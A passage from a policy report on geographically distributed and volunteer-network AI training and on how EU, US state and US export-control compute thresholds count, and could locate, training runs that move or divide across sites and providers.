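A run can therefore lose a whole site and slow down instead of stopping. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. With the chips in eight independent groups, 88% of the available time went into useful training, compared with 58% for conventional training that can continue without its failed machines. Google DeepMind's announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), gives 27% for conventional training. That matches the paper's result for conventional training that cannot continue without its failed machines, which is a weaker baseline.

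Sites can also join partway through. In another experiment, a run with four permanent groups had up to twelve more for part of the time, and finished in 62% of the time it would otherwise have taken. Both runs used the same total computation and reached about the same quality. Douillard, Rush and colleagues mention using revocable machines in distant places as one application. The set of sites in a run could then change from day to day without the run stopping.

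The researchers also tested Decoupled DiLoCo over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Douillard describes this as roughly what existing internet connections between data centers can provide. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data center. Conventional training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange faster links in advance. The test is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary connections are enough for Decoupled DiLoCo at this size than it is of an advantage over conventional training.

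### The cost in learning

Between exchanges, each site adjusts its copy independently, so the copies drift apart. The more sites there are, the harder their changes are to combine. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the changes from different sites are almost at right angles to one another when each weight is treated as a dimension. The average of M changes of length R, all at right angles, has length R ÷ √M, so with 16 sites the shared change is about a quarter as long as each site's own. The researchers averaged the lengths and directions separately so that the shared change keeps its full length. With 16 groups, this raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6, although eight groups still scored higher, at 37.6.

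Epoch AI's estimate of the cost uses results that Charles and colleagues published in 2025. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as training with 1.5 times less compute. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for N sites is:

compute needed, relative to one site = 1.5^(log₈ N)

Epoch AI's extrapolation, which it calls naive, gives 2.25 for 64 sites and about 6 for 10,000. This suggests that a developer would do better to use a few large sites than many small ones.

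Splitting a training run into groups may reduce model quality less as models grow. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of three sizes with eight groups and compared them with conventionally trained models. The table gives the models' average scores on text and image tests.

| Parameters | Text, conventional | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, conventional | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
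| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper concludes that the method does better, relative to conventional training, as scale increases. The text scores fit this conclusion, but the image scores don't clearly fit it, because the gap is widest for the middle model. Longer training helped more consistently. With 50 times as much training data for the smallest model, Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher than conventional training on both kinds of test. These results don't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's figure, because a 1.5-fold difference in compute may change such scores by no more than their normal variation.

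Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) report a less favorable result in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* They used DiLoCo to train a small chatbot, which performed worse than a conventionally trained one. They observe that earlier studies mostly measured how well a model predicts text, with little attention to how it performs after fine-tuning. Douillard, Rush and colleagues then fine-tuned their 5-billion-parameter models, with mixed results. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on a mathematics test, against 23.8 for the conventional one, but 18.6 on a knowledge test, against 21.4. Douillard, Rush and colleagues attribute the earlier chatbot's weaker performance to a loss of quality that was present before fine-tuning.

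Updates can be compressed only so far. Cutting each number in an update from 16 bits to 4 increased the model's prediction error by 0.09%, but cutting it to 2 bits increased the error by 32%.

### What volunteer networks have trained

The best-documented large training run over the open internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) described the run as the largest of its kind so far. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could contribute without approval, in return for rewards administered by Bittensor, a blockchain system. At least 70 participants did so during the run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 per round.

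In each round, a contributor trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then uploaded a compressed update. The software divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position:

- full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- compressed block: 64 × 14 bits = 896 bits
- 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Each contributor kept the part of its update it had not sent and added most of it to the next update. This may be why 2 bits were enough here. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

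The reported connection speeds don't quite fit this account. At the stated limit of 110 megabits a second, uploading one compressed update of about 2 gigabytes takes 143 seconds. Presumably the actual connections were faster, or the limit applied to something smaller than a whole contributor.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. For Covenant-72B, that gives:

- 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

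The run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a twentieth of 10^25 and a two-hundredth of 10^26. It took about 81 days, judging by the batch sizes and the length of a round. A network would need about 2,800 B200s to reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time. This run had about 135 in an average round, if each contributor had eight.

The model performs about as well as some conventionally trained models of its size. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 and Llama 2 scored 84.3. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in their data and training recipes. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the comparison how much the low-communication method reduced quality.

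Earlier networks were smaller. INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, had 10 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train on at most 112 H100s. Its contributors needed approval and exchanged updates only every 100 steps. Each exchange took 8.3 minutes, and the chips were computing about 82% of the time.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. It doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because the networks will have difficulty gathering enough chips. But legal thresholds are fixed, so these runs could reach them without catching up. Starting from a run the size of Covenant-72B, 20-fold growth would produce a run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP within a year, just short of the EU's threshold. This is only an extrapolation, and past growth started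 from a very low base.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to spread out. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which separate machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model, sending back only their results. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to train INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but say the spread-out training may not be the reason.

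### Who coordinates the run and who owns the machines

Training runs that use more than one site differ in who controls them. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the machines and there is no central coordinator. A developer that rents from several commercial providers is doing distributed training, because it still directs the whole run.

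| Arrangement | Who directs the run | Who controls the machines | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's linked sites | The company | The same company, or its provider | Frontier models across several data centers, at undisclosed or short distances; a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions |
| Several commercial providers | The developer | Each provider, for its own part | No example among the runs described here |
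| Volunteer network | The project's organisers and its software | Many contributors | Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

Kryś and colleagues discuss using several providers only as a possibility. It should be technically easier than running a volunteer network, since the developer can choose matching machines and doesn't have to check strangers' work for errors or fraud. Two commercial data centers could also easily supply the 2 to 5 gigabits a second in Google's test. But Google used its own facilities and software, so the test provides little evidence about how hard it is in practice to coordinate separate companies.

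Low-communication training also removes most of the cost of sending data between providers. In the earlier example, a site that sends 200 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds sends about 518 terabytes in 30 days. At the charges Li and colleagues found for transfers between one provider's regions, sending that much data costs roughly $10,000 to $73,000. Exchanging at every step would cost a hundred times as much, or up to $7.3 million. Ten thousand H100s cost about $37 million over the same period at AWS's reservation price, so the smaller bill would be negligible and even the larger one might not stop a determined developer.

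Volunteer networks still have some central control. In Covenant-72B, a validator chose which updates to include in each round, and the contributors exchanged them through storage from a single company, Cloudflare. The project's team also changed the training settings partway through. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training project had yet become fully decentralised, although some aim to. The contributors aren't necessarily hobbyists. Eight B200s are expensive, so some contributors were probably renting them from the same kind of provider as any other developer.

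## Deciding what a threshold counts

Suppose a developer trains one model on 600 H100s rented from one provider, then 600 from a second, then 600 from a third, over about 19 months in all. Each provider supplies 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than half the EU's threshold, but the finished model has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over it. 600 chips are also below the limit in the US rule of November 2026. Whether anyone has to report this run depends on what the law counts and whom it requires to report.

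### The model, the customer or the machines

A law can set a training threshold, which counts the computation that goes into a model, or a capacity threshold, which counts the computing power available at one time in one facility or across several connected ones. It can also set a threshold for the computation one customer uses. Moving or dividing a run changes some of these counts but not others.

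| What the law counts | Who is best placed to report it | If the run moves | If the run is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train one model | Developer | The total carries over | The parts add up to the same total |
| One customer's use | Provider | The old provider's count stops and the new provider's starts at zero | Each provider counts only its own part |
| One facility's capacity | Data-center owner or provider | Neither facility's count changes, because the chips stay put | Each facility has its own count |
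| Capacity across connected facilities | Operator of the facilities | The total is the same anywhere in the connected group | The sites count together if they meet the law's test for a connection |
| Chips delivered | Chip supplier | No change | No change |

Only the developer is certain to know the total compute used to train a model. A provider knows how many chip-hours it sold, but the customer may have used them on one model or on ten. A chip supplier knows even less about the training run, although its records have an advantage because chips move much less often than training runs.

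The November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will reach prohibited users. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* in the National Law Review, these reports list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the number of chips and their processing performance. An authority could use them to map where large runs are possible, but not to identify which runs are taking place.

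### Duties that follow the model

The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and therefore classifies it as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers following a year later.

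The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to arrive at the total. It includes later training and the computation used to generate artificial training data, as well as the main run. Developers can use either of two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time, their maximum speed and their utilisation. If a run moves, the developer does this for each site and adds the results. For a run that starts on 2,000 H100s and finishes on 1,000 of the faster B200s, at 40% utilisation:

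- 2,000 H100s × 60 days × 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- 1,000 B200s × 90 days × 9 × 10^14 FLOP a second ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- total ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method estimates computation from the size of the model and its training data, as in the earlier calculation for Covenant-72B. A model with 150 billion parameters and 12.4 trillion tokens also comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An official can calculate this without knowing where the run took place, and can use it to check a figure based on chip-hours. If the chip-hours figure is much higher, the developer either used its chips inefficiently or did work that the second estimate leaves out.

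The guidelines accept an estimate accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the real figure was 1.17 × 10^25. Work that a run repeats after losing its machines has a smaller effect, adding about 5% with the save interval calculated earlier for Meta's run.

Training can also pass from one company to another. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

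California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The law covers anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so a developer can have duties before the run ends. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework.

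New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also required the computation to cost more than $100 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these three thresholds depends on where the chips are. If a run moves from Germany to Japan halfway through, the developer continues the same count, and using four providers instead of one doesn't reduce it. On paper, the law therefore handles mobile runs well. But the developer's figure is hard to check, and Ansari found that authorities had no independent technical means of doing so. A provider that sold a customer 3 million H100-hours could estimate that they produced about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it couldn't tell whether that compute went into a complete run, two-fifths of a run over the EU's threshold, or several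 small models.

### A test confined to one building

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also required reports from anyone with a large computing cluster, defined as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that maximum takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed.

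A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers would have had no cluster to report, even if it used all 120,000 for the same run. The drafters presumably saw little harm in this, since in 2023 most people expected a large run to need its chips in one place. The company would still have had to report the model once its training passed 10^26 operations.

The single-building test had a more serious effect on reports by providers. The order directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report when a foreign customer trained a model that might help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the kind just described. A foreign customer's run across those two data centers would not have met the second condition, however much computation it used.

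BIS proposed the regulation in January 2024. It would also have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, and the duty to report training runs never took effect. The proposed identity checks were based on a separate executive order from 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

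In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried counting chips by country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Many countries would have received a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. Under a license exception for small orders, a supplier could also send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

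Under the Diffusion Rule, moving a run between two countries would have changed neither country's allocation. But the rule also applied a training threshold to the model itself, controlling exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes how this control extended to some models produced abroad with US-controlled equipment. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

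### The US rule of November 2026

The rule that replaced it, published on 19 November 2026, counts the computing power that data centers make available to particular customers. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, and BIS is collecting comments on it. Its main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses.

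According to the law firm Sheppard in the National Law Review (2026), a company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that supplies, or will supply, certain customers with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The rule counts access that the data center gives "to or for" companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to exceed the threshold, as are 334 B200s.

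In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and expects more companies to reach it than would have reached the Diffusion Rule's limit of 26.9 million. But the two figures measure different things. The Diffusion Rule limited shipments to a recipient over a year, whoever its customers were. The new threshold counts only the computing power available to companies tied to embargoed countries, so a data center with 50,000 chips and no such customers counts as zero.

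The wording sets no minimum period, so on its face, 758 H100s exceed the threshold whether the customer has them for a day or a year. The threshold also applies regardless of which model the customer trains, with one exception. Capacity used exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products on a shopping site, is exempt if the supplier reports it to BIS. Katten advises companies to confirm this exemption before relying on it, because the rule's preamble seems to require a license even for recommender systems after 90 days.

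Companies other than the exporter may also need a license. A data-center operator might buy its chips lawfully, serve only European customers for a year and then rent 800 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent. Although no chip has moved, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a license for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, even if that company had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of US content doesn't apply.

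BIS considers license applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Katten reports for direct sales of most advanced chips to the restricted countries.

### Customers behind the customer

The rule covers renting through an intermediary and training on a restricted company's behalf. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble also covers a data center whose direct customer only takes part in such training or provides models to a restricted company. "Providing" could cover a great deal. For example, a French developer might train a model on 1,000 H100s in Japan and then sell it to hundreds of companies, one of them in Beijing. The training capacity was 15.8 million TPP, but it is hard to decide how much of that the data center supplied "for" the buyer in Beijing, because all of it went into the model while only a small share of the model's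 use is in China.

The law firms also describe the restricted companies differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies owned or controlled by people or organisations in the listed countries. Sheppard quotes a license requirement that depends on where a company is headquartered, and mentions direct or indirect ownership and control in the separate instructions for screening customers. On that reading, a supplier must find out about a Singaporean company's Chinese shareholder, but the shareholding alone wouldn't trigger the license requirement. Katten lists 24 countries besides Macau, while Sheppard and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) both give 22, so a company would need to check the current official list.

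The license requirement also depends on what the supplier or operator knows. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Under the new rule, BIS also expects suppliers to obtain information about how a foreign data center checks its customers. If the data center will not or cannot give enough information to verify compliance, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

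When a supplier ships without a license, it may also have to warn the recipient that a later change of use will need one. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in section 744.24(e). The warning makes it harder for an operator to claim later that it didn't know about the threshold, but it doesn't help the operator find out who its customers' parent companies are.

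### Failover between one operator's regions

The rule counts capacity across "linked data centers" as well as at a single facility. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises the definition as facilities connected by physical or digital networks that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Sheppard quotes the phrase "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". A developer or operator therefore can't have two sites counted separately just by connecting them over the ordinary internet instead of a private cable.

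An operator might have data centers in Malaysia and Japan, and a customer with a Chinese parent might train a model on 500 H100s in Malaysia. If those machines fail, the operator's orchestrator restarts the job in Japan from a copied checkpoint. The orchestrator shares the two sites' machines, moves work between them and copies data, so the sites seem to meet every part of the definition. If the customer used 500 chips at each site at once, it would have access to 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold, although each site alone would provide only 7.9 million.

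With failover, the customer uses only one set of chips at a time. If the operator has reserved the second set in Japan for this customer, the customer arguably has access to all 1,000 chips, which again total 15.8 million TPP. If the operator looks for 500 free chips only when the first set fails, the customer never has more than 500, and 7.9 million seems the better figure. The word "access" fits both readings. An operator that offers failover to restricted customers would be wise to record which reading it uses, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document their method.

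A weaker connection is harder to classify. An operator might copy a customer's data to a second region as a backup without running jobs there. In Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, linked facilities share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data, so the backup site would fall outside the definition. Katten's summary has "or" instead of "and", which would include the site, though Katten also requires the sites to act "as a unified whole". Much of the cloud industry keeps backups in a second region, so the choice between "and" and "or" could affect many sites.

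Failover can also move a job into the United States, where Sheppard concludes that the rule doesn't apply because chips installed there have not been exported. On that reading, the job that SkyNomad moved from the western United States to Ohio, Japan, Germany and back to Ohio would have been within the rule's geographical scope only while it was in Japan and Germany. That job used four to eight accelerators, far too few to matter, but for a large customer it would matter whether 400 chips in Ohio count toward the total of a linked data center in Japan. Sheppard's reasoning suggests that they don't, but the phrase "linked data centers" alone doesn't exclude them.

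### Two providers with the same customer

Suppose two unrelated providers each rent 500 H100s to the same customer, which uses its own orchestrator to run one training job on both sets. Each provider supplies 7.9 million TPP, so the customer has access to 15.8 million.

The two facilities could arguably be counted together. The definition, as the law firms summarise it, depends on how facilities operate and does not require common ownership, and low-communication training could make the two work as a unit on one model. The argument against this is that the providers share nothing. Each rents out machines, and only the customer's software connects them. If using two data centers through the same software is enough to link them, a customer can link facilities whose operators do not know of each other.

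Even if the definition covers this arrangement, each provider probably lacks the knowledge on which the license requirement depends. It can establish that the customer has a Chinese parent and that its own share is below the threshold. The screening instructions that Sheppard quotes concern ownership and control, and include no express question about capacity rented elsewhere. BIS might reply that a provider can't verify compliance across linked data centers without asking that question, but whether the facilities are linked is the point in dispute.

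The rule also lets BIS notify companies individually that they need a license for specified items, as WilmerHale notes. If BIS learned of the shared customer, it could notify both providers and avoid arguing about what they already knew. To learn of the customer, it would need someone to combine the two providers' records.

### Several customers and an older test

An operator may have several restricted customers, each below the threshold. If three unrelated companies with Chinese parents rent 300 H100s each, each has 4.7 million TPP and together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear whether the operator must add their totals together. The rule's use of the plural "companies" might suggest that it must. Katten recommends tracking capacity for each customer group, which would count unrelated companies separately.

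The answer would matter a lot to operators that sell revocable capacity. Under a combined count, an operator could exceed the threshold just because a third small customer obtained spot machines. It would need to track the total capacity of all its restricted customers as their jobs start and stop, and would probably need an automatic limit.

A second test has no minimum size. Section 744.23, which dates from 2023, already requires a license to export advanced chips for a restricted company. BIS now interprets this to include chips for a data center where such a company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". A customer using 120 of a data center's 200 H100s would meet this test with only 1.9 million TPP. If the same customer moved to a data center with 10,000 chips, it would use about 1% of them and no longer meet the test. The result depends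 on the size of each data center where a job runs, whereas the new threshold depends on how much compute the customer has.

Data centers that already served restricted companies when the rule came out need a license within 90 days if they provide a "significant volume" of computing power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule doesn't define this phrase. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold, and Katten and Jones Day describe the requirement that way without qualification.

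### Whether BIS may regulate access

The most serious legal question is whether BIS has the power to regulate rented access at all. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and covers exports of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

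BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and considers BIS's authority for parts of the new rule unclear.

The rule formally controls chips rather than cloud services, which helps BIS's case. BIS can refuse an export license because of how the buyer will use a chip, and it can plausibly treat renting the chip to a restricted company as one of those uses. This argument works best for new shipments. It is weaker when an operator already owns the chips and only the customer changes, because BIS then has to treat the change of customer as a transfer of hardware, even though the chips stay in the same rack. Usually only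 the customer changes when a mobile run arrives at an existing data center, so the part of the rule most useful against such runs is also the easiest to challenge.

Sheppard reports that BIS regards the 2023 rule as having always covered rented access, and BIS encourages companies that may have broken it to come forward. This claim about the past looks even weaker. The 2023 text restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China and didn't expressly mention access to chips as a service. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) describes BIS's confirmation in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied to such companies' subsidiaries abroad. But that guidance concerned who may receive chips, and a subsidiary renting time on someone else's chips doesn't obviously receive any.

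### Converting capacity into training compute

The laws and proposals look more alike when converted into numbers of H100s, but some of the results are chip-hours and others are chips.

| Threshold | What it counts | Equivalent in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | A model's training compute | 6.9 million chip-hours | In force |
| California, 10^26 operations | A model's training compute | 69 million chip-hours | In force |
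| New York, 10^26 operations | A model's training compute | 69 million chip-hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110, 10^20 operations a second | A cluster in one data center | 101,000 chips | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 26.9 million TPP | Chips sent to one recipient in a year | 1,700 chips | Withdrawn |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 790 million TPP | A country's default allocation | 50,000 chips | Withdrawn |
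| Section 744.24, 12 million TPP | Access for restricted companies | 758 chips | In force |

Converting a capacity threshold into training compute requires assumptions about time, utilisation and the type of calculation. For 12 million TPP, with 16-bit operations and 40% utilisation:

- 12 million TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17
- 7.5 × 10^17 × 40% = 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second
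- 3 × 10^17 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year

A customer at the US capacity threshold would therefore take a little over a year to reach the EU's training threshold, and more than ten years to reach California's. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because each operation has half as many bits. With 8-bit operations, the same 12 million TPP could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

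A large cluster can exceed the capacity threshold long before it exceeds a training threshold. Ten thousand H100s have 158 million TPP, 13 times the US limit, but in a week they perform only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer in the opening example trained a model that exceeded the EU's training threshold, but never used more than 79% of the US capacity limit at any one time. An official who knows only that a customer had 600 chips would need to know how long it kept them, what it trained on them and whether it had used other chips before.

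## Finding out where a run is taking place

To find a run, an authority has to connect a customer, an account, a building and the chips inside it. Different companies keep the records of each, and the authority usually starts with only one of the four. A tip may give the developer's name, or an export record may list 600 chips and the company that received them.

### The chips, the checkpoints, the orchestrator and the people

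Suppose engineers in Shanghai train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, store the checkpoints in Japan, and run the orchestrator on an ordinary server in Ohio. If an official asked where the run was taking place, any of these four locations could be an honest answer.

The location of the chips determines who can disconnect them and whether the US rule of November 2026 applies. An authority that wants to stop the run permanently also needs to find the checkpoints, because the engineers can resume from them elsewhere. The orchestrator is very useful for finding a job that moves, because it usually has a log of where the job has been and a list of the regions it may use next. Only a government with authority over the people in charge or their company can summon or fine those people.

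Evidence about one of these locations is easily mistaken for evidence about another. Egan and Heim suggest that providers treat internet addresses in a country of concern, or large amounts of data going to and from it, as warning signs about a customer. An address in Shanghai suggests where someone logged in, and heavy traffic may show where the data is stored, but the official can't learn from either that the chips are in Malaysia.

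### The records at each step

An authority that starts with a customer's name can work toward the chips in four steps.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | How long it stays accurate | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer and its owner | Incorporation papers; lists of owners and directors | Provider or reseller; company registries | Until ownership changes, often months or years | The customer's papers and the registry disagree |
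| Obtain the allocation records | Account, machine numbers, start and stop times | Provider | Months for reserved capacity, possibly minutes for spot capacity | Billed hours don't match the machine log |
| Tie the machines to a building | Equipment inventory, lease, power meter | Provider and data-center owner | Until someone moves the hardware, usually months | The building has no such tenant, or draws too little power |
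| Confirm that the chips are there | Inspection report, or a signed reply from the chip | Inspector, operator or chip supplier | Certain only at the moment of the check | Serial numbers are missing, or replies are too slow for the claimed site |

An authority that starts with a shipment of chips can follow the same steps in reverse. It then has to find out which of the building's tenants has the chips and which customer is using them.

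### The customer and whoever is behind it

Egan and Heim model their know-your-customer checks on the ones banks perform. A provider would ask a large customer for proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would also ask for the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider would check the answers against government registries, ask what the computing is for and look into anyone who sublets it.

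The 25% test can miss owners who matter. If five investors hold 20% each, none meets it, but one who appoints the directors may still have substantial control. The provider also has to trace the companies between the customer and those owners, because the November rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a list of individuals may not show.

Egan and Heim would apply the checks only to customers approaching a threshold of total computation. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a provider starts checking at half of that. At the H100 speed assumed earlier:

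- 10,000 chips: 5 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18 FLOP a second) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or 145 days
- 600 chips: 5 × 10^25 ÷ (2.4 × 10^17 FLOP a second) ≈ 2.1 × 10^8 seconds, or 6.6 years

Large contracts often state the total in advance, so the provider could check the larger customer before the run starts. The provider would probably never do a full check on the smaller customer.

Companies may not keep such records even when the law requires them to. According to Egan and Heim, few US banks complied with a reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, because regulators didn't enforce it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports.

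Even accurate checks may identify only a reseller. The provider knows whom it invoices, but only the reseller knows who uses the machines, and that user may have customers of its own. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and reportedly rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Bloomberg drew the $4.6 billion figure from trade records. Nvidia's sales records would presumably list Megaspeed, and a Malaysian data center's tenant list would show its local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, but an official would need Megaspeed's rental contracts to find Alibaba.

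According to a legal advisory published by Mondaq (2026), data-center owners that only lease out space can still be liable under export controls for restricted chips or users in their buildings, even when these arrive through a subtenant. The advisory recommends that owners know which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose.

### What a provider can report

Once an official has the account name, the provider can look up the machines assigned to it. Ansari rates this as possible with current systems, because providers already record the type and number of accelerators, chip-hours, network layout and power use.

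An invoice may give only a monthly total for each region, and a region can include several buildings, so the official needs the log of individual machines. The official can still use the invoice to check the log. If the provider billed a customer for 432,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, the log should show an average of 600 chips in use. If it shows only 400, the official should ask whether the provider left out a second account or region.

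Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, proposed a much less detailed report, in which US providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each part of the world. The report was meant to show how much each country was using, so chips in Malaysia used by a Chinese company would presumably count toward China. The figures could reveal a sudden rise in Chinese demand, but officials couldn't use them to find the building where a run was taking place.

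The allocation log also doesn't show what a job is doing. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which prevents the provider from seeing the customer's data. Software can still estimate from power use and network traffic whether a job is training a model, and Ansari cites tests in which it was right 95% of the time. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is wrong about 5% of each kind:

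- training runs flagged: 50 × 95% ≈ 48
- other jobs flagged: 950 × 5% ≈ 48

Half of the flagged jobs would be false alarms, so a flag is grounds for asking the customer about a job but doesn't prove that it is a training run. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers, and that nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their jobs.

### Power, heat and lists of chips

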